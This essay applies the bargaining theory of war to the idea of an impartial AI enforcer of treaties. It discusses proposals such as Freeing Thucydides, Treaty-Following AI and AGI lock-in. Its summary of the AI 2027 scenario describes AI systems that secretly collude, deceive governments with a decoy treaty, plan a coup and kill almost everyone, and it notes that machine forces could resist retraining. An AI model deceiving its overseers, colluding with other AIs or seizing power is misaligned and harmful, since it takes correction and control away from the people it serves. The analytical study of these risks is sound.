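# Would an Impartial Machine Enforcer End Arms Races and War?

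## Why rivals fight when both would gain by settling

The bargaining theory of war is a group of models in political science that treat war as a failure of negotiation. Two states want the same thing, such as a province or control over a neighbour's policy, and each can either negotiate a settlement or try to take it by force. A war would take lives and money from both and still end in some division of the prize, so in principle both could do better by agreeing on a division beforehand. Yet wars recur, and the political scientist James Fearon gave this puzzle its best-known form in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). He asked what keeps two rational governments from finding a settlement that each would prefer to fighting.

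His answer is that rivals may be hiding something from each other, or may have no way to hold each other to a deal. The second reason has since interested people who think about advanced AI. If states fight because nobody can hold them to their agreements, a machine that could do so, and that both sides trusted, might end wars and the arms races that states run for fear of them. Whether this follows depends on how the theory works, which a simple numerical example can show.

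Fearon wanted to know how war could happen without two familiar causes, though he thought both important in practice. The first is that leaders may be irrational, overlooking the harm of fighting or misjudging where their own actions lead. The second is that rational leaders may enjoy the victory while soldiers and citizens bear the losses. This harder case is a good place to start, as Slantchev (2005) argued in the lecture notes *Causes of War*. If even governments that see their situation correctly and dislike war end up fighting, then goodwill and mutual understanding will not solve the problem, and anger and mistakes will only make it worse.

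### The bargaining range

Suppose two states, A and B, dispute a border province that yields 1 unit of value a year. Both value a unit received next year at 0.95 of a unit today, a ratio economists call the discount factor. The whole stream of yields is then worth 1 + 0.95 + 0.95² + … = 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20. If they go to war, each has an even chance of winning the province for good, but the fighting permanently destroys 20% of its value, cutting the yield to 0.8 a year. The numbers are only illustrative, but the set-up follows *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006), where war also destroys a fraction of the stake.

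War gives A an even chance of getting 0.8 a year or nothing, which averages 0.4 a year, or 8 in all. B's prospects are the same, so together they can expect 16 from a province that was worth 20 before the war. If they divide the yield peacefully instead, each does better than in a war if its share is above 0.4. B's share is above 0.4 only if A's is below 0.6, so any split that gives A between 0.4 and 0.6 is better for both than war. This set of settlements is the bargaining range. The surplus is the amount the two save together by settling, here 0.2 a year, or 4 in all.

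The result holds at any odds. If A wins with probability p and war destroys a fraction d of the stake, A can expect p(1 − d) from war and B can expect (1 − p)(1 − d). These add up to 1 − d, so settling always leaves an extra d for the two to share. If d is 0.2 and A's chances rise to 70%, war is worth 0.56 a year to A and 0.24 to B, and both gain from any settlement that gives A between 0.56 and 0.76. This range is more favourable to A than the one at even odds but just as wide, because its width depends only on how destructive war is. A strong state gets more than a weak one even without fighting, because either side could go to war instead of accepting an offer.

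Even when both sides expect to profit from a war, explaining why they fight requires comparing war with the best available settlement. Many writers before Fearon thought the expected profit was explanation enough. In an example from Slantchev, a territory is worth $10 billion, A has a 65% chance of winning it, and war would cost A $2 billion and B $1 billion. A therefore expects a net gain of $4.5 billion from fighting, and B expects $2.5 billion. A settlement has to give each side at least that much, which takes $7 billion of the territory's value. The remaining $3 billion can be divided so that both sides do better than they would by fighting.

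This argument assumes that each state acts as a single rational decision-maker and bears the losses from its own wars. It also assumes that both sides accept that there is some true probability of victory, even if they estimate it differently, and that neither likes to gamble. A government would rather have half the province for certain than toss a coin for all of it. Fearon compared a leader without this caution to a compulsive gambler who keeps staking the regime until he loses it. He could think of few examples and named Hitler as a possible one. Ordinary caution widens the range of settlements both sides would accept, because a cautious government will give something up to avoid the risk. Finally, the stake must be divisible finely enough for some possible share to fall within that range.

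### Where bargaining breaks down

The easiest assumption to drop is that the parties can divide the stake. If the province is indivisible and must go whole to A or whole to B, the side left with nothing would rather fight for its 0.4, and no settlement satisfies both. Fearon gave the example of the Spanish throne, which two princes could not share. France and Prussia went to war in 1870 after a dispute over which prince should have it. He accepted the logic but doubted that it explains many wars, because states mostly quarrel over several things at once and can trade one for another or pay. The United States bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia, and as late as 1898 President McKinley looked into buying Cuba from Spain to avoid a war over the island. Fearon suspected that when governments treat something as indivisible, the reason is usually domestic politics rather than the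 thing itself. Powell went further and classed indivisible stakes as a commitment problem.

Fearon gives more weight to private information, which is what a state knows about its own strength or resolve and its rival does not. Resolve is how much loss a state will accept to win the stake. Suppose each side in the example believes, based on what it alone knows, that it has a 70% chance of winning. Each then values war at 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 a year and will accept no less in a settlement. Their demands add up to 1.12, more than the province yields. With 20% destruction, this happens whenever both put their chances above 62.5%. At most one of the estimates can be right, and at the true odds there is still a range of settlements that both would prefer to war, but neither government can see it.

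Rational governments that shared their information should arrive at the same odds and find a bargain, so ignorance of this kind does not by itself explain a war. On Fearon's account, they do not tell each other the truth because nothing determines how the surplus from settling should be divided. The worst settlement A would accept is worth 8 to it, and the best it could get is worth 12. A weak state can get better terms by passing for a strong one. A strong state may have to hide its advantages, because an enemy that knows its war plan can prepare against it.

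The Russo-Japanese War of 1904 shows both difficulties. Russian leaders were nearly certain that they would beat Japan, so they made no real concessions over Korea and Manchuria. Japan's chief of staff thought Japan had an even chance if it attacked immediately. The Japanese had a much better intelligence service, and they knew how much a decade of reform had improved their army. According to Fearon, almost all historians who have studied the case closely think Japan would have compromised if Russia had been willing to. But Russia had no reason to believe Japan if it merely claimed to be strong, and Japan would have reduced its chances of winning by revealing how it planned to fight.

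War can also result from a deliberate risk, when one side does not know how resolved the other is. Suppose A and B agree that each has an even chance of winning, but A does not know how much weight B gives to the destruction. An ordinary B will accept any share above 0.4 rather than fight. A determined B, which gives the damage almost no weight, holds out for 0.5. If A offers 0.5, it gets peace and keeps the other 0.5. If it offers barely more than 0.4, it keeps nearly 0.6 when B is ordinary and gets a war, worth 0.4 to A, when B is determined. If A thinks there is a 30% chance that B is determined, the lower offer is worth about 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.54 to A. That is more than the safe 0.5, so a rational A makes the lower offer and accepts a 30% risk of war.

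Asking B what it would do does not help, because B would claim to be determined whether or not it was. On 21 July 1914 the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The warning made little impression in Berlin, where the foreign secretary had written three days earlier that "some blustering" was sure to come from St Petersburg. A threat is convincing only if a bluffer would be reluctant to make it. Mobilising an army meets that condition, but it also makes war more likely. Fearon's evidence is better for hidden resolve than for hidden strength. He found that leaders in a crisis often revise their view of how willing the other side is to fight, but he knew of no clear case in which they took a rival's firmness as a sign that the rival was stronger than they had thought.

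Even when rivals have no secrets from each other, a commitment problem can prevent a settlement. Both sides prefer a deal to war, but the deal fails because one side would later gain by breaking it. In 1939 the Soviet Union wanted some small islands in the Gulf of Finland, which Stalin seems to have considered necessary for the defence of Leningrad. Giving up the islands would have been a small loss compared with war, but it would also have strengthened the Soviet position for the next demand, and Stalin could not commit himself to making no more demands. Finland refused, and the Winter War followed. Fearon says only that this inability to commit may have caused or contributed to the war, since the two sides were also misjudging each other. The same problem can lead a declining state to attack before its rival grows stronger (preventive war), or lead either state to attack for the advantage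 of striking first (preemptive war).

### Anarchy and the missing sheriff

States have no authority above them to police their agreements. Scholars of international relations have long called this anarchy, a term that does not imply disorder. Kenneth Waltz made it the standard explanation of war in 1959, arguing that wars happen because nothing prevents them.

Fearon found the argument from anarchy incomplete. Anarchy leaves states free to fight, but it does not give them a reason to when war would leave A and B with 8 each and an even split would leave them with 10 each. The argument has to show how the lack of an authority prevents the even split, and in its usual form it does not. Fearon made the same objection to the security dilemma, in which a state that arms for its own safety makes its neighbours less safe. A frightened neighbour could still lose less by bargaining than by attacking,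 so the argument has to explain why it does not bargain. Anarchy is also always present, so it cannot by itself explain why some disputes end in war when most do not. Fearon conceded that private information is always present too, but he argued that a model built on a definite mechanism can at least be used to identify which circumstances, such as a large shift in power or small losses from fighting, turn a dispute into a war.

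He made the role of anarchy precise with a story about two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, at no risk to himself, but would much rather they both lived in peace than met in a gunfight in which either might die. Both would therefore be better off agreeing to leave each other alone than fighting. But neither can credibly promise to do so, because each would gain by shooting as soon as the other turned round, and both know it. People who deal with each other repeatedly can often keep agreements without an enforcer, because anyone who cheats can be punished later. That does not work here, since the man who trusted wrongly is dead and cannot retaliate.

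An effective sheriff makes the bargain hold. The two men's preferences and their knowledge of each other stay the same, but either would hang for shooting the other, so neither gains by shooting and each can believe the other's promise. On this reading, anarchy causes war when both sides prefer a settlement that would last if someone enforced it but breaks down because nobody does. How many real wars fit this description is an empirical question, and Fearon himself doubted that leaders often face a situation as stark as the gunslingers'.

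### The machine enforcer

Within a country, people sign contracts with strangers because they know the state will punish whoever breaks one. *Freeing Thucydides*, a LessWrong post labeled "speculative" that credits its main idea to the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, starts from this observation. Sovereign parties have sometimes created an enforcer over themselves, as the American states did when they federated. Rival great powers have not, because there is no institution that all of them would trust with enough force to bind them. The post suggests that an AI system could fill this gap if it controlled weapons and came with strong guarantees that it would keep following a fixed set of rules.

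A machine enforcer is an AI system that can detect and punish breaches of an agreement between rivals, and that no party can redirect alone. All three properties are necessary. The enforcer has to detect breaches because, as in the gunslinger example, a sheriff who never finds out who fired the shot deters nobody. It must also punish breaches hard enough to deter cheating. Suppose A and B agree to equal shares, worth 10 to each, and A could get 13 by cheating. If the enforcer catches every breach, the penalty must exceed A's gain of 3. If it catches only half of them, the penalty must exceed 6. Punishing a major power that severely takes a great deal of force or some other hold over it, which is why the proposal involves weapons.

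The remaining property is that no party can redirect the enforcer alone. If A could give the machine orders, B would be back to relying on A's promises, and A would now have the machine's weapons as well as its own. A and B could still change the rules together. Human guarantors, meaning states or peacekeeping forces that promise to uphold a settlement, have tried to do this job. *Freeing Thucydides* argues for a machine on the grounds that no human institution can offer a comparable guarantee of keeping to its rules indefinitely. The post would also have the enforcer receive and verify each side's secrets, a power beyond the three properties in the definition. A machine might have those properties without this power.

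No impartial machine enforcer exists, and nobody has shown how to build one. *Freeing Thucydides* concedes that inspecting a model's weights, the numbers fixed by training, is not enough to predict how it will behave. Even much more modest ideas remain proposals. *Treaty-Following AI* discusses agreements under which states would deploy only AI agents that meet certain standards, and it lists as one obstacle how intrusively someone would have to monitor states' use of those agents. The machine enforcer is a thought experiment in which we assume it exists and ask how much war and arms racing would remain.

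There are three views on whether an impartial enforcer would end war. One, which *Freeing Thucydides* shares, is that a trusted enforcer would remove the cause of war, because rivals could at last rely on the settlements they already prefer to fighting. Another is that it would end broken promises but leave other causes of war, such as hidden strength, hidden resolve, and stakes that the parties cannot or will not divide. The third is that the conflict would shift to who builds the enforcer, which rules it enforces, and how much each side holds when it takes charge.

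## The case that a trusted enforcer removes the cause of war

In a commitment problem, the rivals lack only assurance that their settlement will hold once one of them can break it. Optimists claim that an enforcer could provide that assurance. We can use the example of the province to calculate how much punishment this would take, and the amount varies a good deal from case to case.

### A rival that is growing stronger

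Suppose A's economy is growing faster than B's, so that A's chance of winning a war will rise from 50% this year to 80% next year and stay there. Both governments know this. If B fights now, it can expect 0.4 a year, which is worth 8 today. If it waits, it gets at most the whole yield of 1 this year. From next year on, A could get 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 a year by fighting and will accept no less in a settlement, which leaves B at most 0.36 a year. That income is worth 7.2 next year, or 0.95 × 7.2 = 6.84 today. Waiting is therefore worth at most 1 + 6.84 = 7.84 to B, so B fights now.

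B would wait if A could promise it 0.37 a year instead of 0.36, because peace would then be worth 1 + 0.95 × 7.4 = 8.03 to B. A would make this promise, since peace on those terms is worth about 12 to it and a war today only 8. But B knows that nothing will stop A from taking back the extra 0.01 next year, so the two states fight now and destroy a fifth of the province.

B attacks because it fears the peace it will have to accept later, when its rival can demand better terms. Fearon pointed out that a declining state in this position can have this motive even if it does not expect an invasion.

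With an enforcer, the two can agree to equal shares permanently, worth 10 to each. Both prefer this to fighting now. But next year A could attack and expect 0.64 a year, or 12.8 in all, compared with 10 from keeping the agreement. To deter A, the expected penalty (its size multiplied by the chance of suffering it) must be more than the difference, 2.8.

This also makes threats ineffective. A might prefer to demand a larger share without fighting. Without an enforcer, B would have to give in, because it has only a 20% chance of winning a war, which makes fighting worth just 3.2 to it. But the demand works only if A would attack after a refusal. Once attacking is worth less to A than the 10 it already has, B can safely refuse.

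The penalty needed to deter an attack also depends on the terms of the agreement. If A gets 0.6 a year, the most B would concede as a constant share, A gains only 0.8 by attacking. If B gets the whole yield in the first year and 0.37 a year afterwards, A gains only 0.2. A fairly weak enforcer could therefore prevent this war if the settlement closely follows the coming balance of power. The declining state would then get little more than it could expect from fighting.

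### The advantage of striking first

Preemptive war can happen even when neither side's strength changes over time. Suppose A and B stay equally strong, but whoever attacks first has a 65% chance of winning. Attacking is then worth 0.65 × 0.8 = 0.52 a year to either side, so each needs at least that much to leave the other alone. Together they need 1.04 a year, which is more than the province yields, so no division is safe. A state that trusts the agreement and is attacked has a 35% chance of winning, worth 5.6 in total.

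Fearon's gunslingers are in this position, and a small penalty is enough to stop them from attacking. Under an even split, attacking is worth 10.4 to either side and peace is worth 10, so any expected penalty above 0.4 deters both. An uneven split needs a larger penalty. If A gets 0.55 a year and B gets 0.45, peace is worth 9 to B. B then gains 10.4 − 9 = 1.4 by attacking, so the expected penalty must exceed 1.4.

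A first-strike advantage has to be large to cause a war by itself. If war destroys a fifth of the province and striking first gives a 60% chance of winning, each side needs 0.48 a year to prefer peace, and any split that gives both at least that much would hold without an enforcer. Above 62.5%, no split can give both sides enough. More destructive wars raise this threshold. If war destroyed half the province, even a state certain to win by surprise would get only 0.5 a year, no more than its half of an even split.

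An enforcer could also deter an attack by lowering its chance of success, for instance by defending the victim. If its help cut a first strike's chance of success from 65% to below 62.5%, attacking would be worth less than an even split, even if the enforcer never punished the attacker.

Sometimes a concession shifts the balance of power, as Finland feared when the Soviet Union asked for its islands. Suppose A's half of the province would include the heights that overlook the rest, and holding them would raise A's chance of winning to 80%. If B agrees to an even split, it gets 0.5 this year and at most 0.36 a year from then on, worth 0.5 + 6.84 = 7.34 today. It can expect 8 from fighting, so it refuses. As with the rising rival, an expected penalty above 2.8 makes the even split safe, because A can hold the heights but can't use them to demand more. The parties could also agree to keep the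 heights free of troops, but someone would have to enforce that promise too.

### Fast shifts in power and the race for advanced AI

Powell found that in all these cases, bargaining breaks down when one side's prospects improve by more than the surplus from one period to the next. In the example of the rising rival, war is worth 8 to A this year and 12.8 next year, which is 12.16 in today's terms. The increase of 4.16 is larger than the surplus of 4. B insists on 8 now and A will later insist on the equivalent of 12.16, so their demands total 20.16, but the province is worth only 20.

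The speed of the shift therefore matters as much as its size. If A's chances rose to 75% instead of 80%, its later demand would be worth 11.4 today, and 8 + 11.4 is less than 20, so the two could settle without an enforcer. They could also settle if A's chances rose to 80% over ten years, at three percentage points a year. After the first year, war would be worth 7.52 to B, down from 8. But if A let B have the first year's yield, B would get 1 + 0.95 × 7.52, or about 8.14, which is more than the 8 it could get by fighting now. War comes only if A's chances jump to more than about 79% within a single year.

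A race for advanced AI could produce such a jump. The state that first built superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly everything, might outgrow the rest of the world, invent weapons that others could not defend against, or learn to destroy a rival's nuclear forces before the rival could retaliate. Any of these might give it a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead that nobody else could challenge. Advanced AI may not give anyone such a lead, but a rival could have reason to attack first if it thought the lead likely enough.

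Suppose A's chance of winning a war is about to jump from 50% to 95%. From next year on, A would insist on 0.76 a year, leaving B at most 0.24. Waiting would then be worth at most 1 + 0.95 × 4.8 = 5.56 to B, while fighting now would be worth 8. If AI also let A win without damaging the province, waiting would be worth less than 2 to B.

In this example B fights because of what A could later do with its AI. If A could commit itself to an even split whatever it built, B would rather let A go ahead than start a war. The usual penalties for breaking a treaty are lost trade, fewer allies and a worse reputation, and these would hardly matter to a state with a decisive advantage. Other states could no longer punish it by force either. An enforcer would have to be in place before A pulled ahead and stay strong enough to punish A afterwards. To deter A from breaking an even split, the expected penalty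 would have to be more than 5.2, or more than 9 if A could win without damage.

*Freeing Thucydides* concedes that faster change makes commitment problems worse, but it argues that higher stakes also increase the pressure to negotiate. If one state is close to a decisive lead, the others have little time left to bargain or threaten, and this may force the leader to offer them terms. A commenter on the post replied that the same fear could just as easily end in war, and that the argument has to show that AI will improve coordination faster than it increases the danger of one side taking everything. In the example of A and B, either outcome is possible, depending on the timing. If the enforcer is ready before the jump, A and B each get 10 instead of 8. If it won't be ready until a year later, B attacks in the meantime.

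States have another reason to settle early, because they don't know who will win the race. Suppose each has an even chance of gaining the decisive lead, and the winner would take the whole province undamaged. Each then expects an average of 10 from racing, the same amount an even split would guarantee. A cautious government would take the split, which also saves the cost of racing.

Carl Shulman, who studies the consequences of advanced AI, argued on the Dwarkesh Podcast that AI could compress centuries of technological change into a few years, so wars that would have been a distant risk might threaten within months. People are better at dealing with near dangers than with distant ones, so he expects a treaty against wars with weapons of mass destruction to become much more attractive. The discount factor in the example also gives near losses more weight. A loss of 20 counts as 19 today if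 it will happen next year, but only as about 1.5 if it is fifty years away.

### Why a machine might manage it

So far the argument applies to any sufficiently strong enforcer that both sides trust. The optimists also have to show why AI could provide one when nothing else has.

*Freeing Thucydides* predicts that competition between states for control of the future will end in one of two ways. One state may grow so fast with the help of AI that it dominates all the others. If no state does and the outcome stays uncertain, states will let their AI systems negotiate an agreement in which each gives up military power in return for the best terms it can get. Either way, a single authority ends up controlling the world's military force. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a world order with one decision-maker at the top a singleton. The singleton described in the post could still leave culture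 and other parts of life alone.

According to the post, a negotiated agreement of this kind requires that AI systems be able to construct the deal and that people trust them to do it. Governments could forbid their AI systems to bargain, but leaders who wanted a deal could negotiate in person or use other systems. Conflicting goals are not much of an obstacle, since states with opposed aims still lose by fighting. The post gives one exception, which is parties that value each other's losses for their own sake. If A and B each counted a loss to the other as an equal gain for itself, both would be indifferent between war and an even split, leaving no surplus to share. The post describes this case as rather contrived.

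Verification is a more serious problem. Either side could sabotage a machine that they train together, and any tool for checking the machine would also need checking. The post argues that the parties need only enough confidence to prefer the deal to the alternative. In the example of the rising rival, B would accept an even split if it thought the enforcer was about 70% likely to work, even if it expected to have nothing better than its poor odds in a war if the enforcer failed. AI systems also allow forms of checking that human institutions do not. Rivals could inspect each other's weights, hold the weights in joint custody, or have their systems train a successor together. The post concludes with a tentative guess that sufficiently powerful AI systems could construct such deals.

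States could start with small deals of this kind and extend them. According to the post, this would likely go fast once it began, because if the terms were acceptable to everyone, each state would rather put its forces permanently out of use than leave the balance of power open to a later challenge.

This version of the argument relies on permanent enforcement, though preventing a particular war may not require it. Suppose the enforcer upholds the even split between B and a rising A for a limited time, after which A is free to use its 80% chance of winning. In the worst case, B then gets 0.16 a year. If enforcement lasts 24 years, B still prefers the agreement to fighting now, because it gives so little weight to what happens afterward. To end war altogether, an enforcer would also have to outlast every later shift in power.

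In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) argue that such an institution is technically possible. They assume artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all relevant tasks at least as well and as cheaply as any person. If a large majority of the world's economic and military powers then set up an institution and gave it the means to defend itself, it could pursue a fixed goal for at least millions of years. One of their example goals is a ban on certain weapons of mass destruction.

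Human institutions change partly because people die and their successors want different things. An AI institution could avoid this by storing its goals digitally, with error correction and copies in many places. It could also preserve whole AI systems that know how to apply those goals to new situations. The systems doing the work might still drift from the original goals as they learn. For difficult cases, Finnveden and colleagues suggest starting a fresh copy of the original system, which has had no time to drift and needs to learn only the facts of the case. The institution could brief several copies differently and have them discuss the answer. It could also frequently reset the systems that do routine work to a well-tested state, or have many systems with slightly different backgrounds vote on a decision.

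On this account, an institution with uncontested economic and military dominance could also deal with outside threats. It could watch everyone else closely enough to stop them from building weapons of mass destruction or a power that rivals its own.

They claim only that such an institution is feasible, and mostly leave open whether anyone would want to build it. Their argument also depends on solving the alignment problem, which means getting AI systems to have the goals their makers intend. Because the argument assumes the powers have already agreed, it gives much stronger support to the claim that a settlement could last than to the claim that rivals would reach one. A lasting settlement would also preserve any bad terms, and they count inflexible, poorly chosen values among the dangers.

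Shulman came to similar requirements by thinking about coups. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he argued that once machines do most of the work of armies and police, a constitution will depend on what those machines are loyal to. He said they must be able to refuse illegal orders, as human soldiers are obliged to. They must also resist illegal attempts to reprogram them, since a plotter could otherwise change their loyalties before giving the order. He wanted people from different factions to examine the machines' motives together and, ideally, to approve them by a large majority.

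Rulers have always had to recruit their soldiers from some part of the population and keep them willing to serve. Shulman suggested on the Dwarkesh Podcast that if AI developers learn to set a system's motives as easily as they now set its behaviour, the builders of a security force will be able to give it almost any loyalty they choose. They could make it loyal to a treaty, but also to a dictator, which is why he puts so much weight on who approves its motives.

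### Three designs

The optimists have proposed several kinds of machine. The enforcer in *Freeing Thucydides* controls weapons and stands above the states it binds. In other proposals, states build the treaty into their own AI agents, or rivals replace their separate AI systems with one they design together.

*Treaty-Following AI* proposes building the treaty into national AI agents. Such an agent carries out its government's instructions but refuses any action that would breach a designated treaty. The treaty might limit automated AI research or forbid AI agents to attack another country's critical infrastructure. It might also commit the leading state to share its later gains from AI with others. That commitment resembles the promise that a rising A could not credibly make to B, and the article lists enforcing such promises over time as one of the difficulties AI treaties face.

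The article calls this a self-executing commitment, because the agents' own design would keep them within the treaty. But agents that only refuse orders do not punish anyone, and a government that can retrain its agents can redirect them on its own. So they are not a full machine enforcer unless someone else verifies what each state is running. Agents might also exploit loopholes in a treaty, whether or not their government tells them to. The article considers guiding their reading of the treaty by having them apply the Vienna Convention's general rules of treaty interpretation, or by setting up special rules and tribunals for each treaty.

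*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) is a detailed scenario about the arrival of superhuman AI, explicitly offered as a forecast and not a recommendation. It has two endings, and in both, the United States and China replace their rival AI systems with a jointly designed successor called Consensus-1.

In the ending in which the leading American company slows down to make its AI safer, China fears that the United States will build an insurmountable lead in AI and considers going to war if it cannot get a mutual slowdown. This is the motive for preventive war described above. Diplomats discuss a pause, a joint research project and an international inspection body, but they agree on none of these, partly because neither government is convinced that the technical safeguards would guarantee the other's honesty. Several months later, the two countries' AI systems propose a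 treaty and an AI, Consensus-1, to enforce it. Consensus-1 puts enforcing the treaty ahead of any later order or attempt to retrain it. Both countries gradually replace their chips with new ones that can run only treaty-compliant AI, at a matching pace so that neither can gain an advantage by backing out.

The replacement starts to deter an attack well before every system has been replaced. In *AI 2027*'s example, a country that breaks the deal when 30% of its systems have been replaced would have to fight that 30% as well as all of its adversary's systems. Inspectors also would not have to find every hidden data centre beforehand, because the country's own replacement systems would be bound to search for them.

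To apply this to the province, assume crudely that a state's chance of winning equals its share of the forces in the war. If A has 80% of the two states' combined forces and 30% of A's forces turn against it, A keeps 56% of the total. Attacking is then worth 0.56 × 16 = 8.96 to A, less than the 10 it gets from an even split.

The table roughly compares the designs under the same assumption. Each figure for a penalty or for forces is the level above which attacking is worth less to the attacker than an even split. The armed enforcer is assumed to fight on the victim's side.

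| | Advantage of striking first | Rising rival | Decisive lead in AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker's chance of winning | 65% | 80% | 95% |
| Value of attacking | 10.4 | 12.8 | 15.2 |
| Expected penalty needed | 0.4 | 2.8 | 5.2 |
| Armed enforcer: its forces, as a share of both states' combined | 4% | 28% | 52% |
| Joint successor: share of the attacker's forces that turn against it | 4% | 22% | 34% |
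| Treaty-following agents: share of the attacker's forces that refuse to fight | 10% | 58% | 91% |

Real wars depend on much more than the size of the forces, so only the differences between the designs are informative. Far fewer machines are needed to deter an attack if they change sides than if they only refuse to take part. Refusal alone would restrain a state with a decisive lead only if nearly all of its forces were treaty-following agents. An armed enforcer needs no control over either state's forces, but against such a lead it would need a force more than half the size of both states' forces combined.

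In *AI 2027*, Consensus-1 prevents war between the United States and China in both endings, with very different results for people. In the slowdown ending, the American AI is loyal to its makers, but the Chinese AI secretly has its own goals and offers to betray its government. The two systems agree to divide the resources of space according to each side's relative power. They then present the governments with a decoy treaty whose enforcement mechanism also enforces their private bargain. The American system tells the White House about both agreements, while the Chinese leadership hears only about the decoy. In 2030, a coup that the AI systems have planned for years brings down the Chinese government, and a world government under obvious American control follows.

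In the ending where the race continues, neither country's AI is loyal to its makers. After both countries have built up enormous arsenals, the AIs propose a successor, Consensus-1, that supposedly wants both nations to flourish. It actually inherits the goals of the two AIs that designed it, and in 2030 it kills almost everyone.

A scenario cannot show that such a machine would work. According to the scenario, binding a superintelligence to a treaty is impossible today but should become easy once developers can reliably align such systems. Still, the story follows the logic of the optimists' case. Two AI systems that do not trust each other at all avoid a damaging fight by building an enforcer that neither can redirect alone. The enforcer upholds the AIs' bargain but does not give the same protection to the governments that thought they were making it.

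## The case that other causes of war would remain

The calculations so far treat each state as a single decision-maker that wants as much of the province as it can get and knows its odds in a war. A skeptic can accept them and still doubt that an enforcer would end war, because some governments do not fit this description. Reliable promises do not help when a leader would lose from the deal or cannot see that it is good.

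Christopher Blattman, a professor at the University of Chicago, gives five causes of war in the Modern War Institute's *The Five Reasons Wars Happen*. Leaders may answer to nobody, so other people bear the losses. They may want something that only fighting can give them, such as glory. They may misjudge the odds, be uncertain about a rival's strength and resolve, or be unable to trust a rival's promises. A machine enforcer would address the lack of trust, and it might reduce uncertainty if it could verify each side's secrets. But it would leave leaders as unaccountable, ambitious and prone to error as before.

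### Leaders with private gains from war

A ruler may keep much of the plunder from a war, or a general may gain power from a victory. In *Political Bias and War*, Jackson and Morelli (2007) define a leader's political bias as the leader's share of the gains from war divided by the leader's share of what the country puts at risk. A leader with a bias of 1 weighs a war as the whole country would. If both leaders have a bias of 1 and treaties are enforceable, one country can always pay the other enough to avoid a war. They suggest this may be why democracies rarely fight each other, provided democratic leaders tend to be less biased.

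Suppose A and B hold equal shares of the province and A's leader has a bias of 3. War gives A an even chance of raising its income from 0.5 to 0.8 a year and an even chance of losing the 0.5. On average, the country would lose 0.1 a year. The leader counts the possible gain three times, and so expects a net gain of 0.5 × 0.9 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.2 a year.

B can still buy peace, because A's leader also counts a payment three times over. A payment of about 0.07 a year is enough, and B would pay up to 0.1 to avoid a war. If the bias is above 5, however, the leader wants more than B would pay. If both leaders have a bias of 3, both want the war and neither will pay to prevent it, even though settling would save the two countries 4.

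Jackson and Morelli also found that enforceable treaties can encourage countries to choose such leaders. A's citizens would gain by picking someone with a bias of just under 5, who could get them nearly 0.6 a year instead of 0.5. B would pay because the treaty guarantees that A will then leave it alone. But circumstances may change after A has chosen its hawk. If a war would destroy only 10% of the province instead of 20%, the same leader wants more than B will pay, and the two countries fight. This problem arises when the enforcer upholds whatever bargain the parties strike under threat of war. If it instead guarantees the even split and punishes any attack, A's hawk has little to threaten B with.

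A government may also want a war because winning would help it stay in office. Powell modelled this with a state, A, with two factions. Suppose A's ruling faction keeps 80% of A's income and gives the other faction 20%, which is just enough to prevent a rebellion. The ruling faction has a 40% chance of staying in power if there is peace, and a 90% chance if A fights and wins. If A loses, both factions get nothing.

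In peace, the ruling faction expects 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 44% of whatever A has. After a victory, it expects 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74%. An even split of the province is therefore worth 0.44 × 0.5 = 0.22 a year to the faction. A can expect 0.4 a year from fighting, so war is worth 0.74 × 0.4 = 0.296 to the faction. Peace would match that only if A's share were 0.296/0.44, or about 0.67, but B will concede no more than 0.6. The faction therefore goes to war, although A as a whole would do better under the even split.

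Powell found that such wars are more likely when the state has a good chance of winning, when war destroys little and when holding power is worth a great deal. In this example, a settlement becomes possible again if war destroys slightly more than a quarter of the province.

Powell classed this as a commitment problem, but the promise that nobody can trust is between the two factions. Under an even split, the opposition could promise the ruling faction 0.296 a year whoever governed and keep 0.204 for itself, which is more than the 0.104 it can expect from a war. Both factions would gain from this bargain, but the opposition would have no reason to honour it once in power.

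An enforcer that only upholds treaties between A and B cannot supply the missing guarantee, because the factions don't break any treaty by failing to agree. To supply it, the enforcer would need authority over A's domestic politics, including the power to protect politicians' incomes after they lose office. A country might give its own courts that power, but giving it to a machine shared with a rival is a much larger step.

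### Glory, vengeance and spite

Some leaders want a war even though they understand how much damage it will do. In E-International Relations' *Interview*, Blattman says that leaders who seek personal glory and a place in history are willing to accept losses for an intangible gain. Suppose A's leader otherwise shares the country's interests but values the glory of a war at 6. War is then worth 8 + 6 = 14 to the leader, but B would concede at most 12. Any glory worth more than 4 eliminates the bargaining range, because settling leaves the two states 4 better off in total than war. A smaller value only narrows the range.

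The desire for revenge has the same effect. In Next Big Idea Club's *Why We Fight*, Blattman says that the gang leaders he knows in Chicago do not want wars, because gunfights hurt drug sales, but that some fight anyway because another gang killed a brother or a best friend. People may also refuse a settlement for the sake of an ideal. Blattman's example is the Ukrainians, who would not accept serious limits on their sovereignty even when Russia seemed much stronger.

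Spite is a desire for the other side to lose, whatever it has done. If A and B each count a loss to the other as half as good as an equal gain for themselves, the bargaining range shrinks from 0.4–0.6 to about 0.47–0.53. If they count the two equally, no surplus is left, as in the exception that *Freeing Thucydides* allows. If they care even more about the other's losses, no division is acceptable to both. A settlement remains possible if only A is spiteful. Even if A cared only about keeping B's share small, it would find a settlement that left B 0.4 a year as good as a war that left B 0.4 a year on average.

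Optimists can reply that pure spite is rare. Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni (2022), in *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?*, ask when better design could keep advanced AI systems from fighting each other. The part that lists the causes of such conflict, Clifton's *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, calls pure spite "prima facie quite unlikely", along with a refusal to ever stop punishing a rival that rejects one's preferred terms.

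Milder spite is harder to dismiss because it narrows the bargaining range, which makes every other obstacle to agreement more dangerous. Clifton also describes how AI systems might become spiteful. Training that selects the systems that do best relative to their opponents can reward a system for giving up some of its own score to lower everyone else's. This matters for proposals in which rival AI systems negotiate the settlement or build the enforcer.

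### Misjudged odds and clashing demands

A leader who misjudges the odds may fail to see the surplus even though it still exists. Suppose B correctly believes that each side has an even chance of winning, but A's leader is convinced that A has a 90% chance. The leader will accept no less than 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 a year, and B offers at most 0.6, so they cannot agree. The same happens whenever the leader's estimate is above 75%.

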